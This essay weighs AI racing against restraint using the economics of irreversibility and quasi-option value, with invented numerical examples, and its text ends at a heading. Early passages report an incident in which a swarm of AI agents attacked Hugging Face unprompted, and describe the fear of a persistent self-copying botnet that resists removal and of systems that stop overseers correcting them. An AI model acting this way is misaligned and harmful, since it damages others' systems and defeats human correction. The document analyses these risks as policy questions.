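# Reversibility and Option Value in Choosing Between AI Racing and Restraint

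## The choice between racing and restraint

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, most of them in the United States and China. Those companies and the two governments have to decide how fast to proceed before anyone knows how dangerous the next models will be or what the competition will do. Racing means developing frontier AI as fast as one's resources allow, or nearly so, to stay ahead of a rival or overtake it. Restraint means deliberately developing it more slowly than one could. Much of the disagreement is about which outcomes would be irreversible. Advocates of restraint fear an AI system that humans can no longer switch off or correct, while advocates of racing fear a Chinese lead that the United States could never overcome.

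### Who sets the speed

AI laboratories choose between racing and restraint day to day, when they decide how many chips go to research, when a training run starts and what a finished model may be used for. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay calling on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the rivals who backed him. It also quotes David Sacks, the investor who had been the White House "AI czar", who replied that a company scared of its own unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission."

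Sacks is right that no law forces a laboratory to hurry, but a laboratory that slows down alone may fall behind the others. For that reason, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for more than voluntary restraint by individual companies. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then common limits among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic took the first step on its own. Some forms of the second are legally difficult without government help, and the third is a matter for governments.

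The US and Chinese governments were unenthusiastic about the proposal. President Trump responded within a day that the United States leads China and that he wants to keep it that way. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Chinese state media described the proposal as an American containment strategy. There was some progress by November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, applauded a US–Chinese hotline for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline does not slow AI development.

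Restraint comes in two main forms. A pause is a halt, meant to be temporary, to some or all frontier training or research. The best-known request for one, a 2023 open letter, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Pacing means running frontier research below full speed, and Amodei explicitly says that what he calls pacing does not halt training. Pacing could be a cap on compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI) or a limit on using AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* separates both of these from a policy that people often confuse with them, in which laboratories build at full speed but hold finished models back for longer safety tests. This policy delays public access but isn't pacing, because capabilities inside the laboratory keep growing.

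The choice between racing and restraint can be made in steps, and a speed chosen this quarter can be revised next quarter. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents such steps as experiments and that the delay could grow. Under his proposed law, no one could use a much more capable model to advance its successors for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. A permanent ban, which some people want, would be the exception.

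### Two arguments about what cannot be undone

The argument that racing leads to irreversible outcomes starts with recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because this is increasingly happening. He thinks that, left unchecked, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. He also points to an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. The damage was small, but he worries that a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned with its makers' intentions, might within six to twelve months take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that keeps running whatever its victims do.

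"Persistent" is the most important word there. Developers can withdraw an ordinary bad product, but they cannot withdraw a system that copies itself onto other people's machines and resists removal, and a system more capable than its overseers may prevent them from trying. The delay looks recoverable, since a laboratory that declines to train a model this year can train it next year. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders take this reasoning to its conclusion with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Casar on the bill: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

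Waiting only helps if somebody learns something in the meantime. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, which left researchers little to study. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. In his view, an extra year or two of alignment research (the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This argument for delay would be weaker if the research turned out to require studying the more dangerous models.

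Delay can cause harm even without a rival. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If faster AI brings faster cures, slowing it by a year would mean that some patients die before a cure arrives, and those deaths are as irreversible as any harm that restraint might prevent.

The lost-lead argument is that restraint would let a rival catch up. A lead is the number of months a follower needs to match what the leader can do today. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months in a June 2026 television interview and concluded, "So really, every month counts." He thought an approval regime for AI modelled on the one for medicines could lose the race. A month later, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on a ranking of models for building web interfaces, he warned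 again that the United States was in danger of losing, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Trump's version of the argument is "whoever wins AI wins," as quoted in Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, give the fullest statement of why a lost lead would stay lost, though they reject the argument. It holds that the first nation with highly capable, smarter-than-human AI will dominate the world order, possibly forever, and that the loser will at best be dominated and at worst be destroyed in a one-sided war. Anthropic gives a more political reason in its paper on AI leadership in 2028. It argues that the political systems in which the most advanced AI first appears will shape the rules and norms for its use, and that if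 regimes that treat AI as a tool of repression set the frontier, that is a bad sign for their own citizens and for everyone else.

Amodei accepts both arguments and connects them in his September essay. He argues that US companies' lead over authoritarian regimes limits how much democracies can pace, or slow, AI development. If they slow by more than that lead, he writes, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). He therefore thinks some of the lead can be used for safety work, while Sacks, who counts every month, thinks none of it can be given up.

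Suppose both sides normally work at speed 1, and that for T months the leader works at speed s and the follower at speed r. The lead then shrinks by (r − s) × T months. If America starts six months ahead and works at half speed for a year while China continues at normal speed, America loses its whole lead. If Chinese laboratories slow to three-quarters of their normal speed because they have fewer new American models to learn from, America keeps a three-month lead. These figures are only illustrative, but much of the disagreement about whether America can slow down without losing its lead is about r. ChinaTalk expects r to fall, since Chinese laboratories gain a great deal from following closely behind.

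### The same form, and the same weakness

Advocates of restraint and advocates of racing both argue against taking a step that removes an option they may later want. The first group wants to keep the option of stopping and correcting, while the second wants to keep the option of being first, and some of the second group also want to be able to slow down later from a position of safety. Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of keeping a choice open until one has learned more. Because each side can say that the other's policy cannot be undone, that objection alone is not enough to decide between them. The decision requires comparing how likely, how bad and how permanent each loss would be.

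An option is also worth nothing to someone who will never use it. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, kept hearing in Washington that a larger lead would make people more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how large, nobody had a clear answer, and she fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent objection to regulating speed. Amodei's other promise, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody can build AI safely, has a similar gap. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger behind thezvi, finds no explanation of how the company would notice this or why it would then act. Neither option is worth much without a stated trigger, which would be a large enough lead in the first case and a danger sign in the second.

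### Races with and without a finish line

Whether a lost lead can be regained depends on whether the race is definite or indefinite, a distinction Prasad and Welch draw in *AI Race*. A definite race has a finish line, and the first to cross it wins permanently. Relative positions along the way don't matter, so the hare's early lead over the tortoise was worth nothing. Their other example is settling the Moon, where a second arrival would find the first colony very expensive to dislodge. In an indefinite race, which has no finish line, position matters at every moment, as it does for two hikers fleeing a bear, but a competitor who falls behind can recover. Their historical example is the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War, in which neither side secured an irreversible lead.

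Prasad and Welch want the United States to compete, but they class AI as an indefinite race, in which a country that falls behind can catch up. On its own, that classification undercuts the strong form of the lost-lead argument, which holds that a lost lead is permanent. They give two reasons the harm could still be permanent. First, if China develops transformative AI before the United States, the gap in economic output could grow exponentially. Second, if Chinese leaders believed they had reached parity with the United States but did not expect it to last, they might decide to move on Taiwan while they could. The permanent harm in this second case would come from the war, since the lead itself could be recovered. But the risk of war does not obviously favour racing. Goldstein and Salib point out that merely expecting one country to leap ahead could push the other into a preemptive war,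 and racing creates that expectation.

The exponential gap is a third kind of race. It has no finish line, and each step ahead is worth more than the one before. Goldstein and Salib say that such races have momentum. In their illustration, an AI 5 percent better than the rival's brings roughly 5 percent more output, and one 10 percent better brings 20 percent. If AI speeds up the growth that pays for better AI, a lead could compound until the rival has no hope of catching up, which would in effect give the race a finish line. They add that momentum gives the least reason to race when the two sides are nearly level, since the first steps ahead are worth little and the opponent can match them. They propose an agreement to call off the race, which requires an opponent willing to sign and a way to check that it complies.

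The claim that every month counts is harder to defend than it sounds. If the race has a finish line, only the order of arrival matters, so a leader who gives up three months of a six-month lead and still arrives first has lost nothing. If it has none, lost months set the leader back badly, but the leader can recover. The claim can be defended by arguing either that being ahead helps a leader pull further ahead, or that nobody knows where the finish line is or how fast the rival is moving, so each month of lead protects against a wrong guess. The argument from uncertainty seems the better one to test against evidence, and it is compatible with giving up some of the lead.

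China's government, on one reading, does not expect the AI race to have a finish line. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of staying a year or two behind in models while putting AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than America does. A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything would be unlikely to accept reaching it second.

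Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what the leader in an AI race is ahead in, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in models turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant, we should assume that the United States would still control it. The self-improving AI that would make a lost lead permanent is the same AI that advocates of restraint expect to escape human control. Evidence that the race has a finish line therefore strengthens the case for restraint as well as the case for racing.

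### Three questions to ask of any move

An irreversible move is usually one that would take so long to undo, or require giving up so much, that the decision-maker would not undo it. Few moves are strictly impossible to undo, so irreversibility is a matter of degree. It depends on how long undoing the move would take, what the decision-maker would have to give up, and what would stay changed afterwards, including anything the rival did in response.

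A cap on research compute is easy to reverse because the chips are still there. A laboratory can lift its own cap with one decision, while lifting a legal cap takes as long as the legislature or agency needs. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that America's edge lies more in its stock of compute than in a few months of research. A cap on use does not reduce that stock. Lifting the cap does not restore the (r − s) × T months of lead lost while it was on, or undo anything the rival did with the time. Parrack takes seriously the possibility that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Even then, the loss is permanent only if China crossed a finish line, or built up unstoppable momentum, while the cap was on.

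Publishing a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, is very hard to reverse because anyone can then download the model, keep it and change it. Most of China's leading AI companies publish the weights of their best models, according to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and writes about AI risk. A developer can delete its own copy, but it has no realistic way to retrieve the others, since nobody has a list of who holds them. A rival that has already built on the model also keeps what it learned. A developer that withholds the weights today, however, can still publish them next month. Permanence matters little for a mediocre model, which better ones soon make irrelevant, but a model that can help somebody build a biological weapon can still do so after better models have appeared.

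## Quasi-option value for a single decision-maker

In the early 1970s, economists studying disputes over wild land faced the same asymmetry that arises in publishing model weights. An authority can leave a valley alone this year and still dam it next year, but if it builds the dam, the valley is lost for centuries. *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (1972), by Anthony Fisher and colleagues, treats such losses as a separate problem from pollution. Its examples are clear-cutting a redwood forest and building a hydroelectric project in the Grand Canyon.

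Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, criticized studies of environmental damage for treating uncertain costs as known. They showed that in some important cases this uncertainty lowers a project's net benefit, so a good policy would usually restrict the project somewhat. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year in two articles, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974) and another on what he called the irreversibility effect. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, credits all three with opening up the study of decisions that may be worth postponing because information arrives over time.

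The word "quasi" distinguishes their idea from an older "option value", which concerned people's dislike of risk. Quasi-option value exists even for someone who cares only about average outcomes. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, all at once, as the OECD notes in its discussion of cost–benefit analysis.

Arrow and Fisher described the effect as a reduction in the benefits of development. Michael Hanemann later gave it a sharper definition, which he analysed in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989). On his definition, quasi-option value is how much more waiting is worth to someone who will learn more before the next decision than to someone who won't.

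### Why learning never makes waiting worth less

Fisher and Hanemann (1989) derive the result in *Option Value* for a tract of wild land over two periods. A planner chooses how much of the land to develop in each period and can never undo development. The planner knows the benefits of developing land now but not what developed or preserved land will be worth later. Benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop everything or nothing.

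Let θ be whatever the planner doesn't yet know, such as whether a plant on the land will turn out to have medical uses. If the planner waits in the first period, D(θ) is the total payoff from developing in the second period, and N(θ) is the total payoff from never developing. E is the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities.

A planner who learns θ before the second period can pick the better option in each case. Waiting is then worth the average of the better payoffs:

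E(max{D(θ), N(θ)})

A planner who learns nothing has to pick one option for all cases. Waiting is then worth the better of the two averages:

max{E(D(θ)), E(N(θ))}

Quasi-option value is the first quantity minus the second:

QOV = E(max{D(θ), N(θ)}) − max{E(D(θ)), E(N(θ))} ≥ 0

Quasi-option value cannot be negative because, for every θ, the larger of D(θ) and N(θ) is at least as large as either one. The average of the larger payoffs is therefore at least as large as the average of D(θ) or the average of N(θ). (Fisher and Hanemann reach the same conclusion from Jensen's inequality.) A planner who learns something can always ignore it and do what an ignorant planner would have done, so learning can't make the planner worse off, and it helps whenever it would change the decision. If one option is best whatever θ turns out to be, the quasi-option value is zero.

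The value of developing now is the average payoff E(R(θ)), where R(θ) is the payoff from developing immediately. Learning doesn't raise this value, because the planner has no decision left to make when the news arrives. A calculation that leaves out learning therefore gets the value of developing now right but undervalues waiting, so the correction always favors waiting.

Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the size of the correction with a partly hypothetical case. Researchers had found a wild relative of corn in Mexico's Sierra de Manantlán, and breeders hoped to use it to develop corn that grows back every year. If someone had already replaced the wild plants with a modern hybrid, breeders would have lost that chance. Fisher and Hanemann assume a 25 percent chance that preserving the land yields any benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and a 90 percent chance that developing it does, up to $7 billion.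 The expected future benefits are $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation.

Even so, the quasi-option value is $0.328 billion. Developing at once makes sense only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored learning would develop for any immediate gain. The corn case shows that the chance to learn can have substantial value even when preservation looks like a poor bet on average, here by a factor of four.

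### An invented example with AI

Suppose a laboratory without rivals must decide whether to race to a much more capable AI now or wait a year. All the numbers here are invented. The AI is dangerous with probability 0.2. Racing now has a value of 100 if the AI is safe and −300 if it is dangerous. If the laboratory waits, it learns whether the AI is dangerous, but the benefits of a safe AI arrive a year late and are then worth only 90. Racing to a dangerous AI has a value of −300 in either year, and never racing has a value of 0.

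| Policy | Safe (0.8) | Dangerous (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race now | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Never race | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then race | 90 | −300 | 12 |
| Wait, learn the truth, race only if safe | 90 | 0 | 72 |

A laboratory that considers only racing now or never racing compares 20 with 0 and races. If it also considers waiting but expects to learn nothing, it compares 20 with 12 and still races. If it expects to learn the truth by waiting, it compares 20 with 72 and waits. The quasi-option value is 72 − 12 = 60, which is enough to change the decision.

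All of that 60 comes from the dangerous case, which has a 0.2 chance of occurring and in which learning saves the laboratory from a loss of 300. Fisher and Hanemann suggest that one could measure quasi-option value by asking decision-makers what they would pay for the information, given that they have not yet acted. A laboratory already committed to waiting should pay up to 60 to have the answer by next year.

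Waiting can be worthwhile even if research might not settle the question. Suppose that a year of research settles it with probability q and otherwise teaches nothing. Waiting is then worth 12 + 60q, which is more than 20 once q is above roughly 0.13, so the laboratory should wait even if it has only a one-in-seven chance of finding out. Waiting can also be the better choice when delay reduces the value of a safe AI by much more than 10. If research is certain to settle the question, waiting is better as long as a year's delay reduces that value from 100 by less than 75, including any loss from a rival taking the lead.

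These margins are wide because the example assumes a disaster three times as large as the benefit. If the loss were 100 instead of 300, waiting would make sense only if the chance of getting an answer were above 0.4. People who accept the theory can therefore still disagree about AI, since they may differ on how bad a disaster would be, how likely it is, how much would be lost by waiting a year, and how much anyone would learn in that year.

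### The Dixit–Pindyck option value

Economists who study business investment use a different concept of option value, which is easy to confuse with quasi-option value. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, starts from the observation that a firm usually cannot recover the money it invests but can often delay investing to learn more about prices and costs. In a 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared the chance to invest with a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later.

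Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the gain from being free to choose when to invest. It equals the value of the best choice when the firm may invest now or later and will learn in between, minus the value of the best choice when it must invest now or never. In the AI example, the best choice with free timing is to wait, worth 72, and the best choice between now and never is to race now, worth 20. This option value is therefore 52, compared with a quasi-option value of 60.

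Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the Dixit–Pindyck option value and the quasi-option value were equivalent, and published the argument in a journal in 2000. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof. They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and the pure postponement value, which is the gain or loss from delaying if nothing is learned in the meantime. In the example, waiting without learning is worth 12 and racing now is worth 20, so the pure postponement value is −8. Adding this to the quasi-option value of 60 gives a Dixit–Pindyck value of 52.

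*Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann option values equivalent?*, by Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, adds that quasi-option value assumes nobody invests in the first period. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, similarly describes quasi-option value as the value of learning, given that one waits, and the Dixit–Pindyck value as the net gain from waiting, given that one will learn.

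Splitting the 52 into 60 and −8 is more useful for the dispute about AI than the total. Advocates of restraint mostly make claims about the 60, which depends on how much researchers would find out and how much harm that would prevent. People who say that every month counts are claiming that the 8 is far too low. The two sides could agree on one number and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree on the other.

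Traeger also gives a decision rule that prevents a common mistake. Call the average gain from acting now, compared with never acting, the net present value. It is tempting to wait only if the quasi-option value is larger than the net present value. But a laboratory that waits doesn't give up the whole net present value, because it can still race next year. Traeger calls the value of being able to act later, without having learned anything, the simple option value. In the example it is 12. Acting now is right only if

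net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value

With the original numbers, the laboratory should wait because 20 is less than 60 + 12. If the chance of danger is only 5 percent, it should still wait, though it gains only 5.5 by doing so. Racing now is then worth 80, while waiting is worth 85.5, the sum of the quasi-option value of 15 and the simple option value of 70.5. This case shows the mistake more clearly, because comparing 80 with the quasi-option value alone would favour racing.

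Traeger finds the Dixit–Pindyck value simpler if it is used only as a decision rule. The decision-maker waits if the value is positive and follows the ordinary calculation if it is zero. He prefers the quasi-option value together with the simple option value for showing the trade-offs.

### When acting now is still right

Quasi-option value corrects a calculation that ignored learning, but acting at once can still be the better choice after the correction. In a small example from Traeger, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0 with equal probability. Starting it a period later multiplies the cost and payoff by a discount factor β, which is below 1 and falls as the loss from delay grows. Starting now has an expected value of 1. Waiting is worth 1.5β if the decision-maker learns the payoff before deciding and β otherwise, so the quasi-option value is 0.5β, which is always positive. But waiting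 is better only if β is above two-thirds. If β is lower, the decision-maker should start at once, without the information.

In the AI example, the chance of danger has a similar effect. The table keeps all the other invented numbers as they were.

| Chance of danger | Race now | Wait without learning | Wait with learning | Quasi-option value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 92 | 82.2 | 88.2 | 6 | Race now |
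| 0.05 | 80 | 70.5 | 85.5 | 15 | Wait |
| 0.20 | 20 | 12 | 72 | 60 | Wait |
| 0.30 | −20 | 0 | 63 | 63 | Wait |
| 0.90 | −260 | 0 | 9 | 9 | Wait |

At a 2 percent chance of danger, learning is worth 6 to a laboratory that waits, but the laboratory gives up 9.8 by waiting, so it should race. The example also shows why Fisher and Hanemann separate quasi-option value from the ordinary value of information, which is how much better off the decision-maker would be overall for being able to learn. A laboratory that will race anyway has no use for the answer, so the ordinary value of information is zero, while the quasi-option value is still 6. Fisher and Hanemann prove that quasi-option value is never less than the ordinary value of information. Quasi-option value is what information is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, so a large one isn't enough to justify waiting.

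The quasi-option value is largest when the chance of danger is about 23 percent, and it falls towards zero at both ends. People who are nearly sure that AI is safe, or nearly sure that it is dangerous, have little reason to wait for evidence. Making the disaster worse doesn't raise the quasi-option value much. If a dangerous AI caused a loss of 3,000 instead of 300, the value at a 20 percent chance of danger would rise only from 60 to 72, because a laboratory that expected to learn nothing would not race anyway. Somebody who opposes racing because extinction would be immeasurably bad is relying mostly on the size of the loss, and hardly at all on quasi-option value.

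Ignoring learning can also make a laboratory too cautious. If it must choose between racing now and never racing, the laboratory races when the chance of danger is below 25 percent and otherwise gives up for good. If it can wait and learn, it races at once only when the chance is below about 3 percent, and otherwise waits, keeping the option to race later. At a 30 percent chance of danger, giving up for good would forgo the expected value of waiting, which is 63. The theory therefore supports a pause in some cases where it does not support an irreversible ban.

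### What the result assumes

The analysis so far assumes a single decision-maker whose payoffs depend only on its own choices and on how dangerous AI is. In Fisher and Hanemann's model, for example, no one else will dam the valley while the planner waits. A rival could change the value of waiting, and could also respond to the decision to wait.

Information is more valuable before racing than after it because development is irreversible. Suppose the laboratory could race, discover the danger in time and shut the system down, with a total loss of 30 instead of 300. Racing now would then be worth 74, slightly more than the 72 from waiting, so the laboratory should race. The calculation therefore depends heavily on whether humans could still switch off a dangerous system.

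The theory also assumes an all-or-nothing choice, which fits a dam better than AI, since a laboratory can run its research at half or three-quarters speed. According to *Information and the concept of option value*, some of the conclusions need changing when development can take many levels between none and full. The proof that learning never lowers the value of waiting still holds, because it compares only what can happen after a full stop. But it no longer follows automatically that a decision-maker who expects to learn should always develop less in the meantime, so the case for pacing needs a separate argument.

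Waiting has to be reversible. In the example, the laboratory can race next year and still collect 90 if AI is safe. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that delay often loses much of the benefit of a good action and can make the action impossible. If waiting were certain to rule out racing later, for example because a lost lead could never be won back, it would be worth nothing in the example and the laboratory should race for its 20.

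Finally, the information has to arrive whether or not anyone develops. Fisher and Hanemann call this "independent learning" in their note *Quasi-Option Value* (1985). They think the assumption suits wild land, because researchers learn what a species is good for by studying it, and clearing its habitat wouldn't help. Mäler likewise sets aside cases where people must invest in finding information, while conceding that human activity affects what people learn. The assumption is much more doubtful for AI, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in models that nobody has built yet.

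## Theory when both choices are irreversible or only action teaches

The planner in Arrow and Fisher's theory loses nothing permanent by waiting. A government deciding whether to cut greenhouse gas emissions risks a lasting loss either way. If it cuts them and warming turns out to be mild, it can't recover what it spent on replacing power stations. If it keeps emitting and warming turns out to be severe, the gases will stay in the atmosphere long after it stops. Economists worked on this problem in the 1990s. In the choice between AI racing and restraint, a lead given up for nothing corresponds to the wasted spending, and harm from racing corresponds to the gases.

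### Sunk costs and lasting damage

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes two opposite reasons for caution. A government that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, to avoid damage it can't undo. It may also want to invest less in pollution control, to avoid buying equipment it turns out not to need. According to Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Kolstad proved that if pollution control has no sunk costs, faster learning means lower emissions today, as Arrow and Fisher would expect, but that once part of the cost is sunk, the effect can go either way.

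An example in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows how close the choice between acting now and waiting can be. Factories emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and 2 percent of the accumulated stock disappears each year. Each ton in the stock costs society $20 a year. In ten years that cost will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability, and stay there. The government can end emissions at any time by spending $2 billion, which it can't recover. Ending them now brings benefits of $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost–benefit analysis favours acting now. But if the government waits ten years and acts only if the cost rises to $30, it saves $1.330 billion of spending on average and suffers $1.243 billion of extra damage, so waiting is better by $87 million.

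Small changes reverse that answer. If only 1 percent of the pollutant disappears each year, the extra damage from waiting rises to $1.492 billion, and the government should act at once. Pindyck also considers a government that can recover part of its spending by cancelling the policy later. With his original numbers, acting now becomes the better choice if the government can recover more than about three-quarters of its spending.

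In Pindyck's example, waiting means continuing to emit, so the AI equivalent is continuing to race, and acting corresponds to restraint. The example therefore favours continuing to race while learning if a lost lead cannot be regained and the harm from racing fades. It favours restraint if the harm lasts or if most of the lead can be regained.

More uncertainty favours waiting in this model, even though it makes the worst case worse. If the cost per ton will become $0 or $40, with the same average as before, the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", meaning that the value of waiting depends on how much the government would regret its spending if the pollutant turned out to be harmless. The effect can be large when information arrives continuously, as in his 1998 paper. With a 4 percent discount rate, and a damage cost that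 has no trend but fluctuates by about 20 percent a year, the government should act only when the cost reaches twice the level at which acting would ordinarily break even. This multiple is the same however long the pollutant lasts, although the break-even level is lower for longer-lasting pollutants.

Pindyck's government can still act in year ten, after bad news, and the pollutant then starts to disappear. But a laboratory that has built a system it can't switch off has no useful decision left by then, so the same principle doesn't make uncertainty about dangerous AI a reason to keep racing.

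The economist Charles Sims writes that in the climate literature, sunk costs often have a larger effect than irreversible environmental damage. He re-examines this result for a pollutant with a tipping point, which is closer to what people fear from AI. Kolstad's companion paper, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), found no significant effect from the accumulation of greenhouse gases. Ulph and Ulph's *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997) disputed the common view that the prospect of better information calls for larger emissions cuts today. Times Higher Education reported their conclusion as a warning that cutting emissions now would be economically damaging and that increasing them might even be beneficial.

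Lasting gases have so little effect partly because governments would probably keep emitting something even after bad news. In these models, irreversibility means that emissions can't fall below zero, which matters only if people would later want to remove gas they had already emitted. Somebody who learned that a self-copying AI was dangerous would certainly want to remove it. The climate results are therefore a better guide to gradual harms from racing than to a single disaster.

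### When better information favours flexibility

In 1980, Larry Epstein published a general test for whether the prospect of better information should make someone commit more or less now. Let x be how much they commit now, and let π be the probability they will assign to danger after the news arrives. J(x, π) is the best outcome they can then expect, and Jₓ is how much a little more commitment adds to it. Better information spreads the possible values of π further apart without changing their average. If Jₓ is concave in π (its graph bends downwards), this spread lowers the average of Jₓ, so the decision-maker should commit less now. If Jₓ is convex (its graph bends upwards), they should commit more. If it is neither, the test is inconclusive. Ulph and Ulph show that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither condition.

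The invented laboratory from the single-decision-maker case does satisfy one. Suppose it puts a share x of its effort into racing now and holds the rest back until next year. Racing now is worth 100 − 400π, and the effort held back is worth whichever is larger, 0 or 90 − 390π, so

Jₓ = (100 − 400π) − max{0, 90 − 390π}

The first part is a straight line and the part subtracted is convex, so Jₓ is concave. Better information therefore favours holding more back, which is an argument for pacing as well as for a full stop. But if the laboratory could also abandon effort already committed to racing after bad news, the first part would contain a maximum too, making it convex. The difference between two convex functions need not be concave, so the argument no longer holds in general. Attitudes to risk complicate it further, since Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*,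 find that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only under some of them.

### A lead that may not come back

In the base example, waiting a year and learning the truth is worth 72, while racing now is worth 20. Suppose that waiting loses the lead for good with probability q, and that this outcome is worth −100, a third as bad as a disaster. (The earlier q, the chance that research settles the question, becomes s below.) Waiting is then worth

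(1 − q) × 72 − q × 100 = 72 − 172q

This is more than 20 as long as q is below about 0.30. The limit depends heavily on how bad a lost lead would be. If losing the lead were as bad as an AI disaster (−300), waiting would be better only if q were below 0.14. If it merely left the laboratory with nothing, waiting would be better for q up to 0.72.

The probability q should include only permanent losses of the lead. Suppose waiting has a 0.5 chance of losing the lead, but the laboratory can regain half of all lost leads with little loss of value. The chance of a permanent loss is then 0.25, and waiting is worth 29, which still beats racing. If the laboratory could never regain a lost lead, waiting would be worth −14. Advocates of racing therefore need evidence about how often lost leads can be regained, as well as how quickly rivals catch up. They also need to count only the risk that waiting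 adds, since a laboratory that races can lose its lead too.

Waiting might also fail to produce an answer. Let s be the probability that it reveals the truth. If q is 0.1, waiting is worth

0.9 × (12 + 60s) − 10 = 0.8 + 54s

and it beats racing only if s is above about 0.36. The required chance of learning rises quickly with the risk to the lead:

| Chance of losing the lead for good (q) | Chance of learning needed for waiting to win (s) |
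|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 |

A 10 percent risk of losing the lead is tolerable if a year of safety research has a 50 percent chance of settling the question, but not if it has a 20 percent chance.

### When only developing teaches

We have assumed so far that the laboratory learns while it waits. In 1984 Jon Miller and Frank Lad, and separately Myrick Freeman, showed that option value can favour development if the information comes from developing. A pause in which nobody builds anything may have an s close to zero, and the laboratory would then give up a year for nothing.

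Learning from development is useful only if it happens while there are still decisions to make. A laboratory that discovers a danger by causing a disaster learns too late. The argument for learning through development is therefore strongest when development proceeds in small steps. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, analyses a related choice, in which companies adopting AI can deploy it fully, run a limited pilot or wait. A pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of the skills it builds exceeds its cost. More uncertainty about future AI makes both pilots and waiting more attractive but doesn't change the value of deploying immediately. Tewari leaves out competition between firms.

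The base example gives a similar result without a rival. Suppose that waiting alone has only a 10 percent chance of revealing the truth. Waiting is then worth 18 and racing is worth 20, so racing is better than waiting. A contained trial that costs 5 and has a 60 percent chance of revealing the truth is worth 43. If a dangerous AI caused the full disaster during half of such trials, the trial would still be worth 25, because a laboratory without the trial would race and face the same danger. If a dangerous AI always caused the disaster, the trial would be worth only 7. So the need to learn by doing can justify building a first version without justifying a race, provided that the first version is much easier to contain than the last.

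People may also learn too little from small steps. Gerlagh and Liski (2018), in *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, study a world in which people learn about climate damage from warming itself. They find that the carbon price should grow faster than the economy while past warming is still too slight to reveal the true long-run cost, and more slowly once warming has become informative. A few harmless years are weak evidence of safety if conditions were never severe enough to reveal the danger. Likewise, the good behaviour of models too weak to cause a disaster is poor evidence about models strong enough to cause one.

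### Would the same argument have stopped the industrial revolution?

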